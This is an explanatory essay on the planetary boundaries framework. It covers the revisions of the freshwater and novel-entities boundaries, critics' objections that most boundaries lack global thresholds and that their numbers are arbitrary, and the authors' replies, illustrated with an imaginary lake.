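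The 2015 revision kept the global figure and added limits for individual rivers, each set at the safe end of its range of uncertainty. For months of low flow, it gave a range for withdrawals of 25% to 55% of the average flow and set the boundary at 25%. For months of high flow, the range was 55% to 85% and the boundary 55%. The reasoning was that a river's fish and plants need a larger share of the water when there is less of it.

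In 2023, Richardson and her co-authors switched to measuring the share of land with disturbed streamflow or soil moisture, and they set the boundary at the upper edge of that share's natural variation. Even without human disturbance, droughts and floods push some land outside its usual range, and the share varies from year to year.

The freshwater boundary is set at the edge of natural variation, not at a level known to be dangerous. Most other boundaries allow change beyond natural variation because, as Richardson and colleagues explained, the planet can absorb some disturbance. The extinction boundary, for example, is ten times the background rate. Staying within natural variation is almost certainly safe, but it may be much safer than necessary, and the framework is based on little evidence about how much more disturbance the water cycle could take. The high-risk line for water, 50%, is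 a round number of the kind that critics call arbitrary.

The new measure covers far more than the old one. It reflects the effects of dams, irrigation, deforestation and climate change, and it counts land that has become too wet as well as too dry. It is also harder to act on, because governments could divide the old limit of 4,000 cubic kilometres among countries, but no government controls the share of the world's land with unusual soil moisture. A country's soils could dry out because of emissions elsewhere even if it stopped irrigating.

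### Novel entities: from no number to zero

The 2015 revision renamed chemical pollution "novel entities", to cover new substances, new forms of old ones and modified organisms. Like the 2009 version, it gave no figure for the boundary. It also expressed doubt that defining one would serve much purpose, because more than 100,000 substances were on the market and their effects varied from place to place.

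Most of these substances also have no natural background level to compare with, and no single measure could cover all the ways they do damage, according to IKHAPP's *Defining the risk presented by novel entities*, a summary from a knowledge hub on plastic pollution. *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats* (2026) recounts that Linn Persson and other chemical scientists suspected as early as 2013 that these substances posed many separate threats and had no single boundary.

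The concern was a chemical whose disruption of a vital process is unknown at first, is discovered only once it is global, and is hard to reverse. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used for cooling and in spray cans that their makers thought harmless, met all three conditions when they thinned the ozone layer.

In 2022 Persson returned to the question with a larger group that included Carney Almroth. In *Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities*, they judged that humanity had crossed the boundary, although they did not say where it was. They based this judgment on companies producing and releasing new substances faster than anyone could assess or monitor them.

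Jan Kunnas (2022), in *Comment on “Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities”*, objected to that. He wrote that Persson's group had measured "not a planetary boundary, but a societal boundary", meaning the ability of regulators to keep up with industry. He has a point. If governments hired thousands more toxicologists, the measure would improve even if just as much plastic reached the sea. Kunnas still thought people had probably crossed the real boundary without knowing where it was. He compared the situation to the mid-1950s, when the physicist Gilbert Plass estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 3.6°C, but nobody could yet say how much was too much.

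In 2023, Richardson and her co-authors set the boundary for novel entities at zero, arguing that "the only truly safe operating space" is one without them. *Safe and just Earth system boundaries* (2023), led by Rockström, one of those co-authors, proposed limits for several of the same processes but none for novel entities, citing gaps in knowledge about the scale of their effects.

The control variable, the percentage of synthetic chemicals that companies release without adequate safety testing, is less absolute than the argument for it. Any quantity of synthetic chemicals would be inside the boundary if they had all been adequately tested. The percentage can also mislead in both directions. For example, it would fall if companies doubled the number of tested chemicals on the market and kept selling the untested ones, but nobody would be safer.

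### The 2026 proposal to replace zero

In July 2026 Annika Jahnke of the Helmholtz Centre for Environmental Research in Leipzig and 19 co-authors called for a fresh start in *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities*. Six of them had co-written the 2022 paper that declared the boundary crossed, and two, Boris Sakschewski and Levke Caesar, were the lead authors of the 2025 Health Check, which used the zero limit.

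They called a boundary of zero unattainable, and also undesirable because people depend on what these substances do. Companies have registered more than 350,000 chemicals for production and use. Many are mixtures of unknown composition, many break down into other substances that nobody has studied, and companies keep much of the safety data confidential. A boundary of zero also doesn't help regulators choose what to address first, because any release crosses it, whether the amount is small or large and whether the substance is a mild dye or a persistent poison.

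Jahnke and colleagues traced the disagreement to two meanings of "safe". Someone who wants to be "safe from the unknown" cannot accept any substance whose effects remain uncertain, and so sets the limit at zero. They called this pure precaution. Operational precaution accepts a workable amount of uncertainty and tries to keep the combined stress from all substances below the level at which the planet begins to lose its resilience. They thought the other boundaries worked this way.

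Suppose a factory on the imaginary lake wants to discharge a new cleaning agent. Under pure precaution, the town refuses until it knows everything the substance might do. If the town instead follows operational precaution, it checks how long the substance lasts, whether it builds up in fish and what else is already in the water, then allows a discharge that seems well below the level that would cause harm.

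A limit of zero for untested chemicals is easier to defend than its critics allow. Jahnke and her co-authors conceded part of the case, calling the limit logical under a strict definition of precaution. It also follows from the placing rule, which sets a boundary lower when less is known. If the ecologists had studied no lakes, they could not have called any load safe, and the safe end of the zone would be zero. Carbon dioxide has a boundary above its natural level because there is evidence that the planet can cope with some extra, whereas there is no such evidence for an untested chemical. The other boundaries are based on more knowledge, but it is not obvious that they differ from this one in principle.

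CFCs are the strongest argument for pure precaution. A regulator practising operational precaution would have approved them, because they were neither poisonous nor flammable and nobody then suspected that they could damage the ozone layer. No limit based on estimated harm can guard against a harm that nobody has thought of. Testing might also have missed the damage unless it had covered effects high in the atmosphere, so a limit of zero guarantees protection from such harms only if it means that the substances are absent altogether.

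Whether zero is achievable depends on what "adequate" testing means. If it means knowing every effect of every chemical and mixture, nobody will reach zero, and Jahnke and her co-authors are right. If it means passing a demanding but finite set of tests before sale, zero is ambitious but not absurd, and governments already require roughly this of new medicines. Zero makes sense as a rule for admitting new substances, but it is a poor measure of the planet's condition, because nobody can recall the chemicals already in the sediment and the sea, and testing them now would not remove them.

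Jahnke and colleagues proposed three kinds of control variable in its place:

- **Pressure** covers what people make and throw away, such as production volumes and the share of output that is especially persistent or mobile.
- **State** covers what has built up in the environment, measured for example in polar regions, deep-sea sediment and wildlife.
- **Impact** covers the damage. One candidate is to expose living cells to samples of water or soil and measure the toxic effect of everything in them, including substances that nobody has identified.

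Measuring production gives the earliest warning and the best chance of prevention, but it is the least direct measure of harm. Measuring impact tracks harm most closely but gives the latest warning. The proposal therefore combines all three measures. It would also move genetically modified organisms to the biosphere boundary and continue to count as novel entities the metals and radioactive elements that people dig up and spread. Richardson and her co-authors excluded these in 2023 because they exist in nature.

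They did not propose a number. Applying precaution in practice requires an estimate of the level at which resilience starts to erode, and the boundary was set at zero because there was no such estimate. They suggested extra caution where data are poor, and limits based on exposures that cause little or no observable harm, but someone still has to measure those exposures for thousands of substances and their mixtures. If PIK dropped the zero limit before anyone had done so, novel entities would again have no boundary, as in 2009. The count of crossed boundaries might then fall from seven to six even though the amount of plastic in the sea had not fallen.

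## The objection that most boundaries have no threshold

A limit can be set "at a safe distance" only if there is a threshold to stay away from. The imaginary lake's boundary of 40 tonnes makes sense because the water will turn murky somewhere between 40 and 60 tonnes. If the water instead became slightly cloudier with every tonne, nothing in particular would happen at 40, and a town that called 40 tonnes safe and 41 risky would be presenting its own preference as a fact about the lake.

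Critics say that most planetary boundaries have no threshold. The word "boundary" and the count of seven crossed suggest that the planet behaves differently once each line is crossed, but scientists have evidence of that for only a few processes. On this view, melting ice sheets deserve urgency, but the framework extends the same urgency to fertiliser, rivers and farmland, where more disturbance simply does more harm.

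### The Breakthrough Institute's review

The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group in California, made this case in June 2012, when the framework was being considered for inclusion in the closing document of that year's UN sustainability conference in Rio de Janeiro. In *The Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis*, Nordhaus, Shellenberger and Blomqvist (2012) examined the scale at which each process operates and whether it has a global threshold.

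| Process | Scale | Global threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Global | Yes |
| Ocean acidification | Global | Yes |
| Ozone depletion | Global | Partly |
| Phosphorus | Possibly global | Speculative |
| Nitrogen, land use, biodiversity, fresh water, chemical pollution | Local and regional | No |
| Aerosols | Regional | No |

For the six processes without a global threshold, they concluded that a strict limit would mean less degradation and a lax one more, but that there was no evidence the harm would change in kind at the limit. They made this point in a heading, "Non-threshold systems do not have boundaries".

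Nordhaus and colleagues also argued that some of these limits confuse means with ends. Clearing forest matters to the planet largely because it releases carbon, so the limit that matters is the one on climate change. If clean energy could cut emissions more cheaply than a halt to clearing, a government might reasonably allow some clearing and build more wind farms. Rockström and colleagues had answered that gradual processes support the resilience of the whole Earth system. Nordhaus and colleagues accepted that this argument had some force but pointed out that it would also justify boundaries for grazing and fire.

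The classification was hardly in dispute, because the 2009 papers had listed the same six processes among those with no known global threshold. The weak step is concluding that a process without a threshold can have no boundary. The risk of dying in a car crash rises smoothly with speed, yet nearly every country has speed limits, and few drivers think them meaningless. But a speed limit is openly a compromise between safety and travel time, and governments change it when opinion changes. Rockström and colleagues had called their boundaries "non-negotiable", which is much easier to justify where there is a threshold.

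### A tipping point for life on land

A year later Linus Blomqvist, who had co-written the review, joined four academic scientists in a narrower argument about ecosystems on land. In *Does the terrestrial biosphere have planetary tipping points?*, Brook, Ellis and colleagues (2013) accepted that individual forests, lakes and grasslands can tip, but asked whether a worldwide total, such as the carbon that all land ecosystems absorb, could tip too.

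Suppose a country has 1,000 lakes, each with its own threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100 tonnes of phosphorus a year. If every lake receives the same load, each one-tonne rise in that load turns ten more lakes murky. The number of murky lakes therefore rises in a straight line, even though each lake tips abruptly.

The total would jump only if most of the lakes had nearly the same threshold, or if one murky lake could make its neighbours murky. Brook and colleagues similarly argued that a global tipping point becomes likely when the pressure is much the same everywhere and ecosystems respond to it alike, or when strong links carry a change from one continent to another. They thought this might have happened in the oceans about 200 million years ago, when coral reefs seem to have vanished worldwide as a huge natural release of carbon dioxide warmed and acidified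 the sea.

They then tested four pressures and found that none met the conditions:

- **Climate change.** Models suggested that the Amazon might turn to savannah at more than 3–4°C of warming and that northern forests might change abruptly at 3–5°C, but temperature and rainfall change differently from place to place. Carbon released by shifting vegetation was also far smaller and slower than carbon from fossil fuels.
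- **Land use.** Turning grassland into pasture has little in common with turning forest into pasture, and some conversions even increase the carbon that land absorbs.
- **Habitat fragmentation.** Where thresholds exist, they tend to fall when 10–30% of the original habitat is left, but they depend on the species and on the land between the fragments.
- **Species loss.** Diversity helps ecosystems to function mainly at the local scale, and by one estimate people have introduced more plant species than they have eliminated across about two-thirds of the land.

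Some links between continents exist. For example, farms in the western United States feed growing flocks of snow geese, which strip the Arctic marshes where they spend the summer. But Brook and colleagues judged these links too few and too weak to push the whole planet past a tipping point.

They also thought that the idea of a global tipping point does harm, because it may make people complacent if they believe it hasn't been passed and lead them to give up if they believe it has. They estimated that people had already abruptly changed perhaps four-fifths of land ecosystems, mostly long before anyone proposed a boundary.

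Their argument is persuasive for land ecosystems over decades to centuries, but it rests on reasoning about how ecosystems connect, because no experiment can test it on a whole planet. *Non-linear changes in modelled terrestrial ecosystems subjected to perturbations*, a later simulation study, left open the possibility that local and regional collapses could combine into a global one as people use more of the land. The argument also has little bearing on the climate system. In the same issue of the journal, Lenton and Williams (2013), in *On the Origin of Planetary-Scale Tipping Points*, wrote that past global tipping points were rare and arose from interactions across the whole Earth system, not in its loosely connected ecosystems. Lenton was one of the framework's 2009 authors, so the two sides were close on this point.

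### The exchange over biodiversity

The dispute became much angrier in late 2017, when the ecologists Montoya, Donohue and Pimm attacked the biodiversity boundary in the same journal. *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity: Implausible Science, Pernicious Policies* described the framework as a claim that global processes "very generally" have tipping points, and listed extinction as a process that had supposedly passed its tipping point.

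They asked why the rate of extinction, rather than the number of species lost, should make the planet collapse. When Polynesians settled Hawaii some 1,500 years ago, they wiped out so many species that the global extinction rate for those decades would have been exceptionally high, but no global collapse followed. They also warned of a moral hazard. If people hear that growth is acceptable within limits, and the planet is not obviously falling apart, they may conclude that they can go on depleting it.

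Rockström, Richardson and Steffen replied on 20 November 2017 in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework*. They wrote that they had never claimed a planetary tipping point for biodiversity and that they assumed most of the nine processes had none. They quoted their 2015 paper, which described a boundary as "not equivalent to a global threshold or tipping point".

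On the moral hazard, they pointed out that Montoya and colleagues had praised governments' targets under the Convention on Biological Diversity, such as protecting 17% of the land and 10% of the ocean. If people would relax once they were inside a planetary boundary, they would also relax on reaching 17%, and sooner, since that target is easier to meet. This is a fair reply, but the cases differ because nobody had presented 17% as the point at which nature becomes safe.

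The critics, Montoya, Donohue and Pimm, answered in 2018 in *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary*. They welcomed the statement that a boundary is not a tipping point, but said they could no longer tell how boundaries, tipping points, resilience, irreversible change and the safe operating space differed. They also complained that "extinction rate" had become "genetic diversity" on the framework's diagram, and that nobody could measure genetic diversity for the whole planet. Rockström, Richardson and Steffen, who helped develop the framework, gave the final reply in *A doubly frustrating exchange*. They referred the critics to a table in the 2015 paper that defines each process, its control variable and its boundary.

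Both sides were partly right about the definitions. The 2015 table did give units, so anyone can check a figure of 10 extinctions per million species a year. But the extinction rate is only a proxy for genetic diversity, and no table could show how much genetic diversity a stable planet needs.

### What the 2009 papers said

The reply was correct about what the 2009 papers literally said. The longer paper separated boundaries tied to sharp thresholds from those on slow processes with "no current evidence of planetary scale threshold behavior". Montoya and colleagues were therefore wrong to describe the extinction boundary as a tipping point.

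The same charge against the Breakthrough Institute, which the Stockholm authors repeated in 2017, was largely unfair, because Nordhaus and colleagues had quoted that sentence and based their table on the distinction it makes.

In 2009, however, the emphasis was on thresholds. The summary of the *Nature* article by Rockström and colleagues warned that "Crossing certain biophysical thresholds could have disastrous consequences for humanity", and its next line said that people had already crossed three boundaries. Two of the three, biodiversity and nitrogen, had no known global threshold, but a reader could easily have taken them as examples of crossed thresholds. Scientists who did not object to the framework also read it that way. *Thresholds of biodiversity and ecosystem function in a forest ecosystem undergoing dieback*, a field study, states that the concept "depends on the existence of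 ecological thresholds".

Rockström's own later explanations also start from thresholds. On why the planet would leave the conditions of the Holocene, Rockström (2025) wrote in *Diagnosing earth's tipping points*, "The answer to this is tipping points." He listed them among the evidence that had made the framework possible. Eight years earlier, he and his co-authors had written that the framework did not require thresholds. Both statements can be true if tipping points explain why anyone should worry about the planet while individual boundaries need not have one, but the critics' confusion is understandable.

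In their published response to the critics, Rockström and colleagues compared a tipping point to a cliff and a planetary boundary to "the fence near the cliff". The comparison shows clearly why a boundary is not a tipping point, but it is a poor defence of the biodiversity boundary, because they assumed that biodiversity had no global tipping point.

Montoya and colleagues had raised this stronger objection in a box beside their main text. They quoted the 2015 paper's admission that not all the processes have a single global threshold, and replied that any limit on gradual change must therefore be arbitrary. In their first reply, the Stockholm authors explained why biodiversity matters to the planet, but not why the limit on a gradual process should be set at one point rather than another.

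### Searching for thresholds in field experiments

Two of the critics, Montoya and Donohue, then helped to look for thresholds in data in Hillebrand et al. (2020). The study combined 36 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. These contained 4,601 measurements of how an ecosystem responded to a pressure such as warming, fertiliser, fishing or species loss. Each measurement compared a disturbed site with an undisturbed one.

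They reasoned that thresholds should leave a trace in such data. Under weak pressure, few ecosystems would have tipped and the responses would be similar. Under stronger pressure, some would have tipped and others not, so the responses would spread out and might form two separate clusters. They ran three tests on each meta-analysis:

| Test | Meta-analyses showing the effect |
|---|---|
| Do responses change as pressure rises? | 23 of 36 |
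| Does the spread of responses change abruptly? | 8 of 36 |
| Do responses form separate clusters? | 0 of 36 |

Only three of the eight cases fitted a threshold: the effects of land use on mammals, of warming on corals and of fertiliser on the respiration of microbes. In three others the spread widened only at the very strongest pressure, and in two it narrowed. When Hillebrand's group pooled all the data, the spread increased only at the most extreme pressures, which they compared to hitting an ecosystem with a sledgehammer.

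Large responses were common even without thresholds. The weakest pressures sometimes caused a more than fivefold change in what the researchers measured. Helmut Hillebrand, who led the study, warned in idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020) that anyone who waits for a clear tipping point may overlook small changes that add up until people forget what a healthy ecosystem looked like.

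The study cannot show that thresholds are rare in nature. When the group ran the same tests on artificial data with built-in thresholds, moderate random variation was enough to hide them. The country with 1,000 lakes illustrates the problem, because a plot of all its lakes together would show a gradual trend although every lake has a threshold. Researchers who follow one place for a long time often see something different, and a *Special feature* on long-term ecological records reported several cases in which ecosystems had reorganised in response to outside pressure.

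Norberg, Blenckner and colleagues (2022), in *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science*, explained how both findings can be true. Researchers who want to demonstrate a theory collect cases that fit it, while those who want to test how general it is ask what share of all relevant cases fit. Ecologists can therefore know of many lakes and reefs that tipped and still find that most ecosystems respond gradually. Hillebrand co-wrote the paper, as did Sarah Cornell, who had worked on both later versions of the framework.

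The experiments provide even less evidence about the planet as a whole. They were done in individual plots, ponds and stretches of sea, and none could include an ice sheet or an ocean current. Hillebrand's group also listed the experiments' duration as a caveat. If global tipping points arise in the coupled Earth system, as Lenton and Williams argued, experiments on local ecosystems would miss them no matter how many were run.

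In their study, Hillebrand's group challenged the rule that a boundary depending on ecological thresholds should be set at the safe end of the zone of uncertainty. They wrote that without advance knowledge of where thresholds lie, any definition of them must remain arbitrary, "even if precautionary principles are used". To apply the rule, ecologists have to know enough to say where the zone begins.

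Lade and three co-authors (2021), most of them at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, replied that knowing a threshold exists is useful even if nobody can locate it, because it encourages caution and cooperation. One of the experiments they cited, Barrett and Dannenberg's game, is odd support for this claim, because cooperation collapsed when players knew only that the threshold lay somewhere in a wide range.

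Their better argument was that a safe operating space does not need a threshold, only a level of disturbance that people find acceptable. They suggested several ways to set that level, such as by past variation, the services an ecosystem provides, or expert judgement. They even proposed using Hillebrand's data to find the pressure at which responses usually become unacceptable. Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2021) were wary of this as well, because they feared that powerful interests would influence what counted as tolerable and that a limit encourages people to go up to the maximum it allows.

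### Where scientists now expect tipping points

The evidence for thresholds is much stronger for ice, ocean currents and some forests. Rockström counted 16 large parts of the Earth system that show threshold behaviour, six of them in the Arctic. The 16 include the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north, and the Amazon rainforest. He took the estimated threshold temperature for each from a 2022 paper in *Science*, which concluded that warming beyond 1.5°C could tip several of them. He put warming at 1.2°C and expected at least 2.7°C by the end of the century if current trends continue.

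These systems are also connected. Meltwater from Greenland makes the surface of the North Atlantic less salty and therefore lighter, so less of it sinks, which can weaken the currents.

Rockström wrote that Greenland's ice is melting faster than expected and that the south-eastern Amazon now releases more carbon than it absorbs. He called the change in the Amazon a warning sign, which is reasonable because clearing and drying can turn a forest into a source of carbon before it reaches any threshold. He also wrote that the planet's responses still mostly dampen the disturbance, with the ocean taking up about a quarter of the carbon dioxide that people emit and 90% of the extra heat.

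This evidence supports the climate boundary more than the framework as a whole. Scientists estimate the threshold for each of the 16 systems as a level of global warming, so carbon dioxide is the main pressure to limit. The Amazon gives some support to a limit on clearing, because losing trees reduces the rain on which the rest of the forest depends, but that is a reason to protect one region, not to keep a particular share of the world's forest. None of the 16 thresholds is for nitrogen fertiliser or synthetic chemicals. Later evidence largely supports the Breakthrough Institute's table on the narrow question of which processes have global thresholds.

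### Where harm rises smoothly

Without a threshold, the safe end of the zone has no natural position. For the single lake with a threshold somewhere between 40 and 60 tonnes, cutting the load below 40 tonnes gains nothing, which is a good reason to stop at 40.

In the country with 1,000 lakes, each tonne cut keeps ten lakes clear, whether the load falls from 41 tonnes to 40 or from 5 to 4. Only a load of zero harms no lake, so if "safe" means harmless, the rule would forbid fertiliser altogether, much as the zero boundary for novel entities forbids untested chemicals. To allow any fertiliser, someone has to decide how many murky lakes are acceptable.

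Let A be that number, and let k be the number of lakes that turn murky for each extra tonne. The boundary is then

B = A ÷ k

If k is 10, a country that accepts 100 murky lakes would set its limit at 10 tonnes, and one that accepts 400 would set it at 40 tonnes.

A zone of uncertainty appears only when people are unsure of k. Suppose the ecologists know that k is between 8 and 16 ruined lakes per tonne. The safe end of the zone then comes from the worst case, 16, and the far end from the best case, 8.

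| Murky lakes people accept | Zone of uncertainty (tonnes) | Boundary (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5–10 | 5 |
| 240 | 15–30 | 15 |
| 400 | 25–50 | 25 |

The placing rule is still useful here because it guarantees that the harm will not exceed the accepted amount, even if the lakes prove as fragile as the ecologists fear. Better research on k would narrow the zone and might raise the boundary. But no research can settle how many murky lakes to accept, and that choice matters more than the uncertainty does. A load of 10 tonnes is the high-risk line for people who accept 80 murky lakes, but it is well within the boundary for people who accept 240.

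So a boundary on a smooth process is conditional. It is the level people should stay below if they will accept no more than a given amount of harm. Nordhaus and colleagues thought that even the 350 ppm limit for carbon dioxide could be useful if people read it that way. The condition is easy to miss when a chart shows only the number. It is fairly clear for the nitrogen boundary, which comes from a clean-water standard, but the extinction boundary has no stated amount of acceptable damage.

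The freshwater boundary is set at the edge of natural variation, which avoids having to choose an amount of harm. If the lakes received between 2 and 6 tonnes a year before anyone farmed there, the limit would be 6. This gives a definite number that nobody has to negotiate, but harm begins below 6 tonnes, and 60 lakes are already murky at that level.

Cost is also harder to leave out when a boundary has no threshold. The first tonne over the limit does the same damage as the last tonne under it, so a farmer can reasonably ask why one is acceptable and the other is not. The natural answer is to compare what a tonne is worth to farmers with what ten lakes are worth to everyone else, which is the kind of trade-off the framework was meant to keep out of its limits.

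Harm that increases smoothly, without a threshold, can still justify a strict limit if it is permanent. A government that sets a speed limit too high can lower it the next year, and the roads become safer. If it allows too many extinctions, it can slow the losses but cannot bring the species back, even though no threshold was crossed.

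## The objection that the numbers are arbitrary

When *Nature* published the planetary boundaries in 2009, its editors called them "a creditable attempt" to put figures on the limits of human life on Earth. The journalist Kloor recalls in *Advancing the Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis* that the same editorial called most of the exact values and some of the control variables arbitrary. In Scientific American's *Walking the Line*, Linus Blomqvist of the Breakthrough Institute warned that arbitrary boundaries can mislead people who manage a particular region.

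Someone who calls the limit of 10 extinctions per million species a year arbitrary may mean that 8 or 15 would have done as well, that nobody gave a reason for 10, or that scientists chose 10 because of what they value and then presented it as a discovery. One of these complaints can apply to a number when the others don't. For example, a speed limit of 50 km/h could as easily be 48, but traffic engineers can explain it, and nobody mistakes it for a scientific discovery.

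### How the group arrived at its figures

Rockström and his co-authors described their procedure in the supplement to the 2009 papers. They held two small workshops in Stockholm in April and May 2008 and a larger one in Tällberg that June. In Stockholm they proposed processes and control variables and wrote them up in a background report. In Tällberg and afterwards they tested the proposals against published criteria, such as whether reliable data existed for a variable. They combined expert opinion with a literature review and set each value at the cautious end of its uncertain range.

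They also discussed the project with people from business, government and civil society at a forum in Tällberg. Those discussions covered whether the overall approach was relevant and sound, not what the limits should be.

The description gives the order of the meetings but not how members who disagreed settled on a value. Such a procedure makes it unlikely that one person's whim decided a number, but the number can be no better than the experts' evidence. They had a record of ice and carbon dioxide going back 65 million years, but for extinctions they had little more than an estimate of the natural rate.

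### Whether another number would have done as well

The numbers are arbitrary in the narrow sense that another number would usually have worked. For example, nothing in particular happens between 349 and 351 parts per million of carbon dioxide. According to the history chapter *350. Remember that number for the rest of your life*, Bert Bolin, the founding chairman of the IPCC, and the Swedish climate negotiator Bo Kjellén had already argued that science could not identify an exact point beyond which people would be unable to manage climate change.

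Rockström's group did not claim to have found such a point. It published the range of 350 to 550 ppm beside the boundary, and once that range is fixed, the rule of setting the limit at the safe end allows only one value. Any limit on a risk that rises gradually needs a convention of this kind, as a speed limit does. The group still had to choose where the range begins.

How much that freedom matters depends on how close people are to the limit. The table shows how far each boundary given earlier would have to move to put its 2026 reading on the other side. For forests and plant growth, it also gives the result for the 2025 readings, which were much worse. It leaves out novel entities, whose boundary is zero.

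| Process | Status in 2026 | Change that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean acidification | Crossed | Lower the boundary by 0.3% |
| Ozone depletion | Within | Raise it by 3% |
| Land system change | Crossed | Lower it by 15% (by about 21% on the 2025 reading) |
| Aerosol loading | Within | Lower it by 40% |
| Freshwater change | Crossed | Raise both limits by about three-quarters |
| Biogeochemical flows | Crossed | Raise both limits to nearly three times their present values |
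| Climate change | Crossed | Raise the carbon dioxide limit by 22% and triple the forcing limit |
| Biosphere integrity | Crossed | Multiply the extinction limit by ten and more than double the plant-growth limit (triple it on the 2025 reading) |

For most processes, a 10% error in the boundary would not change whether it has been crossed. Ocean acidification is the exception among the crossed boundaries, because choosing a different pre-industrial date is enough to move it back within its limit. Ozone is also close to its limit, but raising that boundary by 3% would put the boundary within 2% of the pre-industrial level.

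The choice to set boundaries at the safe end of the zone of uncertainty matters much more than their exact values. If the group had set every boundary at its high-risk line, only the four processes now in the high-risk zone would count as crossed, instead of seven. People who object to the count of seven are therefore mostly objecting to the amount of caution, which the group chose openly.

### Filling the space below the limit

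*Nature* also invited seven scientists to comment on the framework in its sister journal on climate change. In *The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework*, a review of the first decade of debate, Biermann and Kim (2020) sort the scientists' objections into three groups. Two commentators thought the framework looked too far into the future, two thought some limits were too generous, and three thought some boundaries were poorly defined. The commentator on biodiversity, for example, pointed out that extinction rates have varied greatly over time and doubted that any single variable could represent all of life.

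The scientists who called a limit too generous were assuming that evidence bears on where it should be, so they were not arguing that the number is arbitrary.

William Schlesinger, a biogeochemist who led the Cary Institute of Ecosystem Studies in New York State, worried that people who hear that danger begins at a certain level may feel free to go up to it, and put off acting until it is too late to change their habits. This worry applies even to a well-founded limit. He wrote that changes in the planet's chemistry should cause alarm "whether or not we cross a catastrophic threshold any time soon", as Walsh reported in *TIME*. *Nature*'s editors also feared that politicians would use the boundaries to justify continued damage.

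Schlesinger thought the phosphorus limit in particular was too lenient, according to Scientific American's *Setting Boundaries* (2009). The 2015 revision supported his view by adding a stricter limit for lakes and rivers. Under the 2009 boundary, a government could have read the gap between the actual flow to the sea and the limit as permission to add another 2 million tonnes a year.

Putting the limit at the safe end answers Schlesinger's objection only if little harm occurs below it. That is plausible for ice sheets, but it was false for phosphorus, because the limit protected the deep ocean while the damage was in lakes and shallow seas. The 2009 freshwater boundary had the same weakness, since it left room for people to consume 50% more water.

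### Whether the authors gave a reason

The harshest early criticism of the biodiversity limit came from Legal Planet, an environmental law blog run from two Californian universities. The planetary boundaries group had chosen ten times the natural extinction rate as a preliminary estimate, and the blog's *How useful are “planetary boundaries”?* called that figure "a complete shot in the dark". The post did not make this criticism of the climate boundary, for which the group had explained its reasoning.

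That division was right in 2009, when the climate and ocean boundaries were based on stated evidence and aims, but the nitrogen limit was just a fraction and the extinction limit just a factor of ten. The nitrogen limit is now properly based on clean-water standards. The extinction limit is still 10, and there is no more evidence than before that danger begins there.

The authors were open about how weak some figures were. They called them first estimates, and Jon Foley, a co-author, acknowledged the very large margins of error when the paper came out. Legal Planet thought this was not enough, because readers could easily take up the numbers and ignore the uncertainty. It feared that people who did not share the authors' wish for strong nature protection would feel manipulated, and that scientists would miss a chance to discuss with the public why biodiversity matters.

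### How a convention hardens into a number

A study for the European Commission shows how this can happen even when researchers are careful. In *Environmental sustainability of European production and consumption assessed against planetary boundaries*, Sala, Crenna and colleagues (2020) asked whether the EU's consumption in 2010 fitted within the planet's limits. They used life cycle assessment, which adds up the environmental effects of products from raw material to waste. The official European version has 16 categories, so they needed 16 limits. They took some from the planetary boundaries and others from different sources, and many of these had no zone of uncertainty.

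They gave all 16 boundaries the same zone of uncertainty, running from the boundary to twice its value. They coloured results inside the zone orange and results above it red, for high risk.

The study offers no evidence that risk becomes high at twice the limit, and the framework's own zones do not follow that pattern. The high-risk line is about 1.3 times the boundary for carbon dioxide and ten times the boundary for extinctions. Placing both high-risk lines at twice their boundaries would move the carbon dioxide line from 450 to 700 parts per million and the extinction line from 100 extinctions to 20.

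Fossil fuels and minerals had no published boundary, so Sala and colleagues relied on researchers who think the world should halve its use of materials. They set each limit at half of current global use. The high-risk line was twice the limit, so it equaled current global use. This guaranteed that the world would be on the border between orange and red, regardless of the actual state of these resources.

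The limits for human health also came from a single figure. The World Health Organization's guideline at the time for fine particles in the air, 10 micrograms per cubic metre, implied a tolerable loss of 0.0016 years of healthy life per person per year, or about 14 hours. Lacking separate figures, the study applied the same tolerable loss to cancer-causing chemicals, other toxic chemicals and radiation.

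For fine particles, Sala and colleagues tried three other ways of calculating the limit. The results ranged from about 9 cases of disease a year worldwide to 3.1 million, compared with the 516,000 they used. The two lowest results come from the deliberately extreme assumption that people inhale every particle emitted. The highest is more realistic, and using it would move the world from deep in the red, at about eight times the limit, to orange, at about 1.3 times.

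Sala and colleagues published these alternatives and checked three categories against the framework's original zones, with the same results. Their findings on climate change and land use do not depend on the doubling, because the world was at about eight times the climate limit and sixty times the land limit. But the doubling determines what counts as orange, and a policymaker who sees only the coloured chart cannot tell which colours come from evidence about danger and which from a rule of thumb.

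### Who gets to decide

Rockström and colleagues admitted in 2009 that choosing a safe distance from danger involves judgements about how societies deal with risk. Biermann and Kim argue that this admission had no effect on the process of setting the boundaries. Almost all of the group were natural scientists, none came from the global South, and they did not systematically ask governments or the public what risks to accept.

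Biermann and Kim's main concern is that calling a limit a boundary instead of a target shifts power from politicians to experts. They give the example of a maximum discharge of pollutants into a body of water. If it is a target, politicians weigh pollution against other needs, and voters can hold them responsible. If it is a natural boundary, experts identify it, and politicians only have to make sure that nobody exceeds it. In the imaginary lake, the town council would decide between 40 and 50 tonnes if the limit were a target, but would only enforce 40 if it were a boundary. Critics call this kind of rule by experts a "global expertocracy".

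The distinction hardly matters for ozone, because few people dispute that the ozone layer should recover completely, but it matters a great deal for land and water, where limits affect how people feed themselves. The forest boundary is 75% of the world's original forest cover. European countries cut down most of their forests centuries ago, so much of the burden of meeting the limit could fall on poorer countries that still have theirs, and measuring forests can't settle whether that is fair.

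Green points out that a planetary boundary is a human construction that includes a judgement about acceptable risk. The geographer Castree went further and accused Rockström and his colleagues of promoting their values by "stealth and scientization", meaning that they presented those values as science. He wanted social scientists and humanities scholars to help open a debate about what sort of Earth people want.

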